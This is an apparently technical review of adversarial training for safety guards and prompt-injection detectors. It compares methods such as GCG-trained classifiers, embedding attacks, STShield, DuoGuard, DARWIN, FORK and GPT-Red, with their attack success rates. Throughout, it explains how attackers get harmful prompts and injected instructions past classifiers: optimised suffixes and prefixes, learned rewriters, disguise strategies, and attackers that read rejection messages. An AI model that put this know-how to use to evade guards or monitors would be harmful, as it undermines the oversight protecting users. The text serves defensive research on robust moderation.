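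The inner attack is much smaller than the original GCG. The suffix has 10 tokens instead of 20, and each step tries 128 candidates instead of 512. The number of steps rises from about 8 at the start of training to 64 at the end, because an attack of fixed strength hardly ever succeeded in later rounds. At full strength the search scores 8,192 candidates per example, about 3% of the 256,000 in the original experiments, which makes it practical to repeat the attack. The smallest Pythia model went through 60 rounds and the largest through 5, so that each used a similar amount of computation.

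### How much the training helped

Classifiers without adversarial training were so easy to break that, on three tasks, Howe and colleagues limited GCG to two steps, or 256 candidates, to keep its success rate from saturating. Larger classifiers were not reliably safer. On film reviews, GCG's success rate was almost 100% against the smallest Pythia classifier and below 20% against the largest, but on spam, one classifier was more vulnerable than another about a fiftieth of its size.

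Five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unattacked text usually stayed the same or improved, which is a better result than Mądry and colleagues got with images. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they used more overall.

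The improvement also held against GCG with 128 steps, twice the maximum used in training. That attack tries only 16,384 candidates, about 6% of the original GCG's budget. More computation keeps raising GCG's success rate even against trained classifiers, and the rate below 5% was measured against a fairly small search.

### Attacks that the classifier did not train on

Training against GCG also protected classifiers of all sizes against BEAST, the beam-search attack. BEAST was the weaker attack here, with a beam of 7 and about 1,200 candidates per example, so protection was easier to transfer from GCG to BEAST than the other way around.

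Howe and colleagues also tested whether training on a weaker attack protects against a stronger one. They trained Pythia classifiers on random suffixes, trying over a thousand for each example, and then attacked them with GCG. For small models, the attack's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained less. The researchers suspect that small models rely on simple cues and so benefit from just seeing strange endings, while larger models need to train on better attacks. These results make Adversarial Prompt Shield's near-perfect scores look fragile. Its random-string version trained on even weaker attacks and would probably do much worse against suffixes optimised on the classifier itself.

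Robustness also depends on where the attack tokens go. When GCG inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large Pythia classifiers kept most of their robustness on the spam task. Smaller ones improved more slowly, and some stopped improving. When the tokens went at the start, no model was reliably robust. Howe and colleagues ran this prefix test only once per model because it takes a lot of compute. Changing an early token forces the model to recompute everything after it.

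An attacker can just as easily put the tokens at the front, and Eddoubi and colleagues found that prefixes jailbreak chat models about as well as suffixes do. A defender could respond by attacking several positions during training. Howe and colleagues did not try this, so it is unclear how many extra rounds it would take or whether robustness to suffixes would suffer.

### Attack compute against defence compute

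If both sides can spend more, which one gains? To answer this, Howe and colleagues first measured how an attack's success rate $\rho$ grows with the computation $\kappa$ spent on each input. They fitted straight lines of the form

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a \log_{10}\kappa + b$$

When $\rho$ is small, this is close to the power law $\rho \approx 10^b \kappa^a$. If $a$ were 0.5, an attacker would have to quadruple the computation to double a low success rate. In most cases, larger models had a smaller $a$, so extra computation helped the attacker less.

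They then asked how much computation $A$ an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent $D$ on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a line of slope $s$ means that

$$A \propto D^{s}$$

With a slope of 1, doubling the defender's compute would double the compute an attacker needs. The measured slopes were below 1 for every model size, which favours the attacker. At a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would only double the compute needed for an attack. The slopes were even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

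However, the defender uses the computation $D$ once, whereas the attacker uses $A$ for each input. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining computation succeeded half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The defender thus used about ten times as much computation in total as the attacker used on a single email. A slope below 1 means that the attacker's position improves as both budgets grow by the same factor, but it doesn't mean that attacks take little computation in total. A universal suffix would reduce the total because the attacker could reuse it across inputs, but Howe and colleagues did not test any.

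Larger models shifted the curves in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, attacking a large enough classifier could eventually take more compute than defending it. This extrapolates well beyond the models they tested and assumes that attackers keep using GCG, which the algorithms in *Claudini* already outperform. The comparison also leaves out the compute needed to run a guard on every message, which increases with the guard's size and is why many guards are small.

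### How close the tasks are to moderation

Howe and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers so that they could measure attacks consistently. Only some of them resemble a guard's work.

| Task | What the classifier decides | Resemblance to moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | Close: it filters unwanted messages one at a time |
| Harmless | In which of two conversations the assistant is less harmful | Similar content, but the task is a comparison |
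| Helpful | In which of two conversations the assistant is more helpful | Slight |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | Slight |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two strings are the same | None |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | None |

The Harmless task has the most relevant subject matter, but no classifier reached 75% accuracy on it even without an attack, and guessing would give about 50%. The spam classifiers were about 98% accurate or better, so their results are better evidence of what happens to a competent filter. A seventh task, StrongREJECT, uses harmful requests, but it tests whether chat models refuse them, and Howe and colleagues did not adversarially train those models.

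The success rate also counts making a normal email look like spam as much as making spam look normal. For a guard, the important error is passing a harmful prompt as safe, and an average over both kinds of error could hide how often that happens. Howe and colleagues report overall accuracy on unattacked text but no separate false positive rate, so an operator can't tell from their results how many harmless messages an equally robust guard would block.

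### Attacking the embeddings instead of the tokens

Howe and colleagues suggest that training with an inner attack that uses less compute and searches over a model's internal vectors might change the slopes in the defender's favour.

A language model first converts each token $v_i$ into an embedding, a vector $E(v_i)$. An embedding attack leaves the tokens as they are and adds a small vector $\delta_i$ to each embedding. For a guard, the training objective on harmful prompts would be

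$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \epsilon} -\log p_{\text{unsafe}}\big(E(v_1)+\delta_1, \dots, E(v_n)+\delta_n\big)\Big]$$

The radius $\epsilon$ limits how far each embedding can move. The inner attack can be projected gradient descent, as it was for images. One step, with step size $\alpha$ and loss $L$, is

$$\delta_i \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta_i + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_{\delta_i} L)\big)$$

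The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ shortens any vector longer than $\epsilon$ to length $\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.05$, $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\delta_i = (0.03, 0.03)$, and both gradient entries are positive. The step gives $(0.05, 0.05)$, which has length 0.071, and the projection shrinks it to $(0.035, 0.035)$.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of attack to train chat models. The attack pushes the model towards a harmful answer, and training then makes a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. Each ten-step attack needs 20 forward or backward passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, an earlier method that trains chat models against GCG suffixes. Over a whole training run, R2D2 used 299 times as much computation as the embedding method.

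The trained models also resisted attacks made of real text. On the chat model Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests after embedding training and on 40% after R2D2. The test used only 40 requests, so the gap is 12 requests. A control experiment gives clearer evidence that the perturbations matter. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned another model, Gemma, in the same way but without the attacks, it became no more robust.

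They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest using the first as a proxy for the second because it takes less compute. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation is based on only four models, all versions of Gemma. The result is encouraging, but four models are far too few to justify replacing GCG in a test.

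Harmful requests in the standard datasets tend to be commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". The R2D2 model had learned to respond partly to this grammar. It refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when the request began with "Could you please", and polite phrasing also got it to answer a harmful request. A guard trained on the same datasets could easily learn the same pattern, and attacking its embeddings during training would not correct this.

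### The gap between perturbed embeddings and real text

Users type text, so they cannot enter a perturbed embedding directly. Xhonneux and colleagues set $\epsilon$ at between 5 and 10% of the average length of a token's embedding. Two embeddings of that length at right angles are 1.41 times that length apart, or 14 to 28 times $\epsilon$, so a perturbed embedding will almost never reach that of another real token. A suffix also adds new tokens, whereas the perturbation only moves the embeddings of existing ones. Even an exact solution to the embedding objective would therefore not guarantee protection against suffixes, and any such protection has to come from generalisation.

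Some theoretical work addresses why this generalisation might occur. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer with linear attention, trained on perturbed embeddings and then attacked through the last few examples in its input. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), this analysis helps to explain why embedding perturbations protect against text jailbreaks and suggests an extra penalty term that improves the training. It is not yet known how far a result for linear attention applies to a full-sized guard.

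The experimental evidence is mixed. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. During training, they inserted optimised embeddings into the injected text, trying three positions, each with 5 and with 10 attack steps. Injections succeeded against all six versions more often than against a model trained on fixed text attacks (2.2 to 7.0% compared with 1.8%). Stronger attacks during training lowered the success rate but could badly damage the model's general ability. With the embeddings between sentences, going from 5 to 10 steps cut injection success from 3.3% to 2.2%, but the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 45.2% to 25.9%.

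Chen and colleagues then used text attacks for the rest of their work. The comparison may make fixed text look better than it is, because they give no results for the six versions under the adaptive attacks they used elsewhere. They also inserted new embeddings, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues slightly changed existing ones, so the results don't rule out the original method.

Training on embedding attacks can also destabilise a classifier. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) applied a one-step gradient attack while training toxicity classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models. On the Jigsaw dataset, training collapsed within a few epochs. The paper attributes this to the classifiers' heavy dependence on a few attention heads, through which the perturbations mainly acted. It tested only one perturbation size, and a smaller one might have avoided the collapse.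 Adding attacked texts to the training data was much more effective on another dataset, ToxiGen, where it raised accuracy under attack by 45 percentage points for BERT and 59 for RoBERTa. On Jigsaw, however, it lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 6 and 11 points respectively.

A defender can train on both kinds of attack. *MixAT* (2025) combines text attacks with embedding perturbations when training chat models, and takes about as long as training on embedding perturbations alone. Using the same method to train a guard would put at least some real attack text in the training data.

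### STShield

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used embedding attacks to train *STShield*, a jailbreak detector built into the model it protects. The model writes its answer as usual and then adds one more token, "safe" or "harm". If the token is "harm", the surrounding software replaces the answer with a refusal. Because the model has already processed the conversation, the check added only 0.01 to 0.03 seconds in their tests, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 seconds for Llama Guard.

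The training data consists of 1,000 ordinary instructions, always followed by the "safe" token, and 100 harmful ones. For each harmful instruction, the inner attack targets both the model's refusals and the detector by perturbing the embeddings to make the model agree to the request and then label its own answer "safe". The model answers the perturbed instruction. If a simple rule finds no refusal phrases in the answer, the correct final token is "harm"; otherwise it is "safe". Training teaches the model to produce the same answer followed by the correct token.

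The attack takes 8 steps of size 0.001. Wang and colleagues give no explicit radius, but 8 such steps can't move any coordinate by more than 0.008. (Their update formula, as printed, would raise the attack's loss instead of lowering it, which is presumably a sign error.)

The STShield paper reports tests on 50 AdvBench instructions with five attacks. Two of these, AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter, use a trained language model to write the suffixes. A third, LLM-Fuzzer, repeatedly alters existing jailbreak prompts. The table gives attack success rates, where any answer without a refusal phrase counts as a success.

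| Attack | Vicuna-13B alone | With Llama Guard | With STShield | Llama-2-7B alone | With Llama Guard | With STShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG | 100% | 100% | 30% | 100% | 100% | 12% |
| AdvPrompter | 100% | 98% | 34% | 98% | 96% | 0% |
| PAIR | 36% | 38% | 18% | 18% | 38% | 2% |
| TAP | 28% | 58% | 22% | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 78% | 62% | 28% | 6% | 0% | 10% |

STShield greatly reduced the success of the two suffix attacks. The smaller differences are hard to interpret. Llama Guard can only turn answers into refusals, yet TAP's success rate against Vicuna rose from 28% to 58% when Llama Guard was in place. Either TAP's search went differently or chance played a large part. With 50 instructions, each one changes the rate by two percentage points.

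The refusal rule also overcounts successes. When GPT-4 judged Llama-2's answers instead, AmpleGCG's success rate was 50% with no defence, 26% with Llama Guard and 0% with STShield. By the same measure, the embedding training of Xhonneux and colleagues lowered AmpleGCG's rate only to 44% and left AdvPrompter's at 20%. This is a much weaker result than they reported for their own models, and it suggests that embedding attacks did more to teach the model to label harmful answers than to stop it from giving them.

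Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the training. Without the ordinary instructions, the system blocked every prompt, including normal ones. It did no better than the undefended model when the harmful instructions were removed, but that version was trained only on the "safe" token, so it could not learn when to write "harm". The experiment shows that a detector needs examples of both labels, but not whether perturbed embeddings are better than ordinary text jailbreaks, which could also supply "harm" examples.

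Performance in ordinary use fell only slightly, with conversation ratings on MT-Bench dropping from 6.54 to 6.24 out of 10 for Vicuna and from 6.26 to 6.08 for Llama-2. Wang and colleagues call their five test attacks adaptive, but they don't describe any that optimised for the final "safe" token, as their own training attack does. An attacker who can see the model's weights could run that search with real tokens, and the published results don't cover this case.

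Some newer guards train on attack text aimed at the guard itself. *WARD* (2026), a guard for AI agents that browse the web, trains on prompts written to mislead both the guard and the agent. Existing guards caught far fewer malicious pages when faced with such prompts, while WARD still caught nearly all of them.

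## Training guards against learned attackers

GCG starts a new search for every prompt and does not change the wording of the request. A guard trained only on GCG suffixes may therefore get no training on reworded harmful requests. Some defenders replace the token search with a language model that rewrites the whole prompt. They strengthen this attacker from round to round by training its weights or adding to its written instructions.

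Let $\tilde{x}$ be a rewritten prompt and $p_\phi$ the attacker's distribution over rewrites. The minimax objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim p_\phi(\cdot\mid x,y)}\big[L(\theta,\tilde{x},y)\big]$$

The maximum is now over a single attacker $\phi$ instead of a separate suffix for each prompt. The attacker reads each prompt before rewriting it, so a flexible enough attacker could find the worst rewrite of every prompt, and the defender would lose nothing from the change. In practice, the guard trains only on the kinds of rewrite that this attacker tends to produce.

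Rewriting also worsens the labelling problem described in the section on the minimax objective, because a rewrite can easily make a harmful request harmless. *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains populations of attackers and guards against each other, therefore checks each rewrite. A rewrite gets no reward unless it stays on the original topic and gets a fixed chat model to write an answer that a separate classifier judges harmful. If it does both, its reward is 1 minus the guards' confidence that they should block it, so confidences of 0.71 and 0.24 give rewards of 0.29 and 0.76.

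### DuoGuard's generator and classifier

In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a learned attacker to make up for a shortage of safety data in languages other than English. They started with about two million labelled texts, 81.4% of them in English and the rest in French, Spanish and German. Their guard, DuoGuard, is a half-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5 with a classification layer at the end. The attacker, which they call the generator, is an uncensored eight-billion-parameter model.

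The generator's reward for a text $\tilde{x}$ with correct label $y$ is the guard's loss on it:

$$r(\tilde{x}) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

If the guard gives a harmful prompt an unsafe probability of 0.9, the reward is 0.11. At 0.2, it is 1.61. The same formula applies to safe prompts, so the generator also looks for harmless text that the guard wrongly flags. Each round has four steps:

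1. The generator writes eight new prompts for each existing one, in the target language and with instructions to keep the label.
2. The original version of the generator rates each new prompt for harm from 1 to 5. Prompts from safe originals stay if they score 1 or 2, and prompts from harmful originals stay if they score 3 or more. A filter also removes refusals and prompts whose length differs from the original's by more than 200 characters.
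3. The guard classifies the remaining prompts. Those it gets wrong join the training set, and Deng and colleagues retrain the guard from scratch on the whole set.
4. The generator trains on pairs of its own prompts, one that fooled the guard and one that didn't, and becomes more likely to write text like the first. The method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), also limits how far the generator moves from a reference copy of itself.

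The training set only grows, so the guard continues to train on attacks from earlier rounds. A round takes about 74 hours on a GPU cluster, including 48 hours for the generator to write prompts.

### What the convergence theorem requires

Deng and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, the two updates are best replies in the game

$$\min_{p_\theta} \max_{p_\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim p_\phi}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\phi \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

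The second term penalises the generator for differing from the reference model $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The objective is concave in the generator's distribution and convex in the guard's probabilities, so von Neumann's minimax theorem ensures that an equilibrium exists. Deng and colleagues also prove that alternating best replies converge to it, with the remaining distance shrinking by at least a constant factor every two rounds. The proof assumes that

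- the set of possible texts is finite;
- the guard never gives a label a probability below some $\gamma > 0$;
- the generator produces every possible text with a probability of at least $\alpha > 0$;
- both players find exact best replies among all distributions, including ones that no neural network could represent;
- $\beta$ is large enough.

The last condition is much more demanding than it sounds. The proof needs

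$$\frac{4}{\alpha\,\beta\,\delta\,\gamma^{1+1/\beta}} < 1$$

where $\delta$ is a lower bound on a normalising constant. If there are $N$ possible texts, $\alpha$ can't exceed $1/N$, because the probabilities add up to 1. With two labels, $\gamma$ can't exceed 1/2. The remaining factor, $\gamma^{-1/\beta}/\delta$, is at least 1. Together these facts mean that $\beta$ must be greater than $8N$. With only 1,000 possible texts, it would have to exceed 8,000. The experiments used 0.01.

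The size of $\beta$ determines how strongly the generator reacts to the guard. Its best reply is

$$p_\phi(\tilde{x}) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde{x})\; p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})^{-1/\beta}$$

Suppose the guard gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one text and 0.8 on another, and the reference model is equally likely to write either. At $\beta = 0.01$, the generator is about 130,000 times more likely to write the second text than the first. At $\beta = 8{,}000$, even a text on which the guard gives the correct label a probability of only 0.01 becomes less than 0.1% more likely relative to other texts. The theorem therefore rules out the cycling that Balcan and colleagues proved possible, but only for an attacker that hardly responds to the guard. Training at $\beta = 0.01$ may still converge, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

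### DuoGuard's results

The table compares F1 scores on English text for DuoGuard and a Llama Guard model 16 times its size.

| Benchmark | DuoGuard (0.5 billion) | Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 70.1 |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 |
| Average | 74.9 | 63.4 |

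DuoGuard also took 16 milliseconds per input, compared with 59 for Llama Guard 3, and led by a similar margin in German. But without the RTP-LX benchmark, its average lead in English falls from 11.5 points to 5.2. The seed data includes the training sets of BeaverTails and ToxicChat, so DuoGuard was trained on material much like two of the tests it won clearly.

It is unclear how much the adversarial part of the method contributed. Deng and colleagues report large gains in Spanish and German after the first round of generated data, but that round was 87% non-English, and any extra German text might have improved the German scores. They did not test a fair control, which would be the same amount of generated text without selection for the guard's mistakes. The generated data does seem useful for models other than the guard that helped select it. A one-billion-parameter Llama model they trained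 on the same data reached an English average of 75.7, while a Llama Guard of the same size and base model scored 45.2.

All six benchmarks are fixed collections of text, and the experiments included no attack optimised against the finished guard. The results show that the game is a good way to produce training data, but not whether it makes the guard more robust.

### DataSentinel

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) applies a minimax objective to a detector of prompt injections. The detector is a language model used to identify instructions that an attacker has planted in an application's input. Training alternates between an inner step, which uses gradients to find injected prompts that the detector misses, and an outer step, which fine-tunes the detector to detect them.

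Labels are less of a problem here than in content moderation, because an input with a planted instruction counts as contaminated however the attacker words it. The inner step can therefore change the wording without making the label wrong. Liu, Jia and colleagues report that DataSentinel detected both existing and adaptive attacks on several benchmarks and language models. Later researchers re-examined this claim with their own attacks (see the section on adaptive attackers).

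### DARWIN's disguised prompts

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard against an attacker whose weights never change. The attacker is a language model with a pool of written strategies for disguising a request. The pool grows from 50 strategies to 200 over the run, and the attacker uses feedback from failed attempts to decide what to try next. Qi and colleagues chose a written pool partly because repeated fine-tuning may make a model forget how to produce attacks that used to work, whereas strategies stay in the pool.

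The guard starts as Qwen3Guard, an existing eight-billion-parameter model. Its training loss has one term for the disguised prompt $\tilde{x}$ and one for the original $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Qi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, so both terms count equally. The second term keeps the guard accurate on ordinary prompts. The attacker gets up to 20 attempts to rewrite each original prompt and stops at the first one that the guard misclassifies. If all of them fail, the last attempt goes into the training data. The inner attack therefore looks for any mistake rather than the largest loss, so it may miss a rewrite with a much higher loss. Another language model then removes rewrites that have changed the task or its correct label.

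Training runs for 20 rounds, each with 500 examples: 25 disguised harmful prompts, 225 disguised benign ones, and the originals of both. The whole run uses only 500 disguised harmful prompts, compared with 4,500 disguised benign ones.

The benign prompts stop the guard from treating the disguise itself as evidence of harm. In this training set, 10% of both the disguised and the original prompts are harmful, so a disguise doesn't indicate whether a prompt is harmful. If the attacker disguised only harmful prompts, a guard could classify every disguised prompt correctly by recognising the style. The guard Adversarial Prompt Shield may have similarly relied on recognising its suffixes.

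An ablation supports this reasoning. The table shows the share of benign prompts the guard let through on PIQA, a set of everyday practical questions, and on the benign part of JBB-Behaviors, which tests for unnecessary blocking.

| Training data | PIQA | JBB-Behaviors, benign |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Benign prompts not disguised | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| No benign prompts | 58.2% | 25.0% |

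Both reduced versions detected more harmful prompts than the full one, so a test with only harmful prompts would have ranked them higher. The drop on PIQA is surprising, because its questions are not disguised. Removing the disguised benign prompts seems to have made the guard more likely to block prompts in general. Even the full version blocks 20% of the benign JBB-Behaviors prompts, but YuFeng-XGuard, the strongest of the other guards on harmful prompts, blocks 41%.

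### Fixed attacks and evolving ones

The finished guard had an average HDR of 95.0% on nine benchmarks of harmful prompts, compared with 89.0% for YuFeng-XGuard. Qi and colleagues also trained several versions with the same budget and number of examples, which helps separate the effects of the loop's parts.

| Guard | Average HDR |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, the starting point | 84.7% |
| Trained on a fixed set of attacks from the final attacker | 89.6% |
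| New attacks each round, pool fixed at 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| New attacks each round, pool fixed at 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Growing pool, but no feedback from the guard to the attacker's evolution | 91.7% |
| Full DARWIN | 95.0% |

The full loop missed 5.0% of prompts, compared with 10.4% for training on a fixed set. The fixed set and the fixed pool of 200 use the same strategies, so 2.9 points of the difference come from generating new attacks against the current guard. A growing pool did better than the fixed pool only when the guard's mistakes influenced how it grew. These gaps are a few points each and the training setup lists a single random seed, so the order of the middle rows could easily change in another run.

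A guard can detect nearly all the prompts in a fixed benchmark and still have almost no resistance to an adaptive attacker. Qwen3Guard detects 98.2% of HarmBench's prompts as written, but when DARWIN's attacker could query it up to 60 times per request, 99.7% of the requests got past it. DARWIN's guard detects 99.0% of the same written prompts, but that score alone is no better evidence of robustness.

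### How to read a cross-play table

A cross-play table tests every saved version of the attacker against every saved version of the guard. In the following invented example, Guard 2 trained on attacks from Attacker 1, and Guard 3 on attacks from Attacker 2. Each entry is an attack success rate.

| | Guard 1 | Guard 2 | Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 60% | 20% | 45% |
| Attacker 2 | 70% | 65% | 25% |
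| Attacker 3 | 75% | 70% | 60% |

Numbers that rise down a column show that newer attackers do better against the same guard, and numbers that fall along a row show that newer guards do better against the same attacker. On the diagonal, where each attacker meets the guard of its own round, the numbers barely change (60%, 65% and 60%) even though both sides have improved.

In the top row, Attacker 1's success rate falls to 20% and then rises to 45%, so Guard 3 has lost some of the earlier resistance to this attacker. A developer who tests each guard only on the attacks it has just trained on would see only the 20% and 25% success rates and miss the problem. If Attacker 1's rate had returned to 60%, the guards might be cycling, like the defender who kept switching between G1 and G2 in the section on the minimax objective.

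The largest entry in each column (75%, 70% and 60%) is the best single measure of a guard, but it is only a lower bound on the worst case because the table includes no attackers from outside the loop.

Qi and colleagues saved seven versions each of the attacker and the guard and tested all 49 pairings on HarmBench, with up to 60 queries per request. Later attackers did better against earlier guards, and the attacker with 150 strategies succeeded on 84% of requests against the guard from the 50-strategy stage. Later guards were also better at stopping earlier attackers, which is evidence against serious forgetting. Each guard starts from the previous one's weights, which may help it retain what it has learned.

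### FORK levels off early

Progress stopped much sooner in *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026). FORK's guard checks each action that an AI agent proposes, such as changing a bank payment, and either approves it or rejects it with a message. The agent may need the message to return to its task, but an attacker can also use it to plan the next attempt. The guard and the attacker are language models with fixed weights, and each has a library of written rules, called skills, that other models revise after every round.

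Training used 65 pairs of tasks, and each pair had a benign goal and a harmful goal in the same simulated world. A program checks the state of that world to determine which goals the agent has achieved, so neither side can gain by merely claiming success.

Man and colleagues tested every attacker version against every guard version on these 65 pairs. The attackers' average success rate was 51.0% against the initial guard, 36.5% after its first update and 32.7% after its second. It then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. Each attacker update raised the success rate against the current guard by only 1.6 to 4.7 points, or about one to three of the 65 pairs.

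No attacker version was the strongest against every guard. The guard from the third update was most vulnerable to the second attacker, even though the guard had already trained against a newer one. This could be a small case of forgetting, or chance, given so few tasks. Man and colleagues deployed the guard from the second update, which had the lowest average and worst-case attack success rates, instead of the latest one.

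To reduce forgetting, FORK chooses training opponents from all the saved versions. Let $M$ be the cross-play table, with attackers as rows and guards as columns. The attackers' weights come from

$$x^{*} \in \arg\max_{x} \min_{y} \; x^{\top} M y$$

where $x$ and $y$ are probability distributions over attackers and guards. In the earlier game with two guards and two attacks, this rule would have the guard face A1 and A2 equally often. FORK also adds a small probability for every version, so that none disappears from training completely.

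The next table shows results on scenarios outside the training set, with an attacker that reads every rejection message. All rows use the same agent and guard model, Qwen3-32B.

| Version | ASR | Benign tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 95.0% | 73.8% |
| Untrained guard, fixed rejection message | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Untrained guard, explains its rejections | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Trained against the initial attacker only | 35.8% | 64.2% |
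| Trained against the latest attacker only | 36.2% | 67.5% |
| Full FORK | 31.1% | 68.4% |

Training against an evolving attacker and training against a mixture of old and new opponents each appear to help by about five points. But the untrained guard with a fixed message stops slightly more attacks than the fully trained one. Most of the protection comes from the guard's basic instructions and its access to a trusted copy of the user's request. The training loop mainly lets the guard explain its decisions without revealing much, so the agent finishes more of its legitimate work.

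The same pattern appears with a stronger guard model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The untrained guard reduced the attack success rate from 95.0% to 22.8%. Training lowered it only slightly further, to 22.1%, but raised the share of benign tasks completed under attack from 64.0% to 86.1%. Man and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences may not be reliable.

### GPT-Red trains against the protected models

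Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, against a varied group of language models that were learning to resist it without a separate guard. These defenders carry out ordinary tasks, such as searching the web or writing code, while GPT-Red tries to take control of them by changing one piece of outside content that they read. GPT-Red can test attacks on the defender before submitting a final one. The training used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models.

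The attacker earns a reward when a valid attack succeeds. Automatic checks give it zero if it changes something a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. A defender that refused everything would finish no tasks, so the second requirement discourages blanket refusal, as the benign prompts do in DARWIN.

With a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks. Training against many defenders made it search for each one's particular weaknesses. In one experiment with nine frozen defenders, attacks found on one model did not always work on the other eight. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others.

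In GPT-Red's cross-play results, unlike FORK's, later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, with little sign of forgetting. The difference might come from the variety of opponents or the far larger amount of training, but the two projects differ in too many ways to tell.

Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. They trained on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested on the stronger half, and they also held out whole datasets and all of agentic coding for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on these tests. When GPT-Red generated new attacks against it in scenarios from a 2025 public competition, fewer than 4% succeeded. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 had one sixth as many failures as GPT-5.5, from four months earlier, on its hardest direct prompt-injection benchmark (The Hacker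 News, 2026). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the newest attacker, because GPT-5.5 was also trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red and the two models may differ in other ways.

These results are only indirect evidence for content moderation, because Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red trained less on jailbreaks that seek harmful answers, and on multi-turn attacks, than on prompt injections. Qi and colleagues point out that training the protected model can also reduce its usefulness, and that the protection doesn't carry over to other models, whereas an operator can put the same guard in front of several. Self-play methods often train the protected model anyway. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) gives SEAS as another example and contrasts it with guards that developers retrain on live traffic, which the section on deployed systems covers.

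### Beyond the attackers in the loop

DARWIN's training loop improved its guard against unfamiliar attacks. Qi and colleagues kept some families of attack out of the entire process, then applied 30 strategies from these families to 100 AdvBench requests and tested every guard on the same prompts. The guard from the 50-strategy stage missed 54% of them, and the final guard missed 26%. When the pool stayed at 50 strategies, the final guard missed 49%, and when training ran without feedback from the guard, it missed 38%.

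A miss rate of 26% is still high if an attacker can try again. If each rewrite had an independent 26% chance of getting through, at least one of ten rewrites would get through for about 95% of requests. Real misses probably cluster on certain requests and strategies, which would lower that figure. But Qi and colleagues generated the prompts once and never adapted them to the guard, and an attacker who adapted them would probably succeed more often.

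The projects differ in whether their tests on new material let the attacker adapt.

| Project | What the defender updates | Test on new material | Does the attack adapt to the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuoGuard | The guard's weights | Six moderation benchmarks | No |
| DARWIN | The guard's weights | Unseen attack families | No |
| FORK | The guard's written rules | New scenarios, with a different model as attacker | Yes, within each attempt |
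| GPT-Red | The protected model's weights | New scenarios, with GPT-Red as attacker | Yes |
| GPT-Red | The protected model's weights | Human attacks from the 2025 competition | No |

FORK's test is the most informative of these for a guard, because the attacker is a different language model from the one used in training and reads the guard's messages during the attack. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guard, the attack success rate averaged 14.1% across three agents, compared with 78.4% without a guard. Man and colleagues caution that an attacker who optimised against the finished guard in advance might find other failures. GPT-Red's test is also adaptive, but its attacker is the same one that supplied the training attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks except one, which Wallace and colleagues attribute to a grading error, but people had written those attacks against older models.

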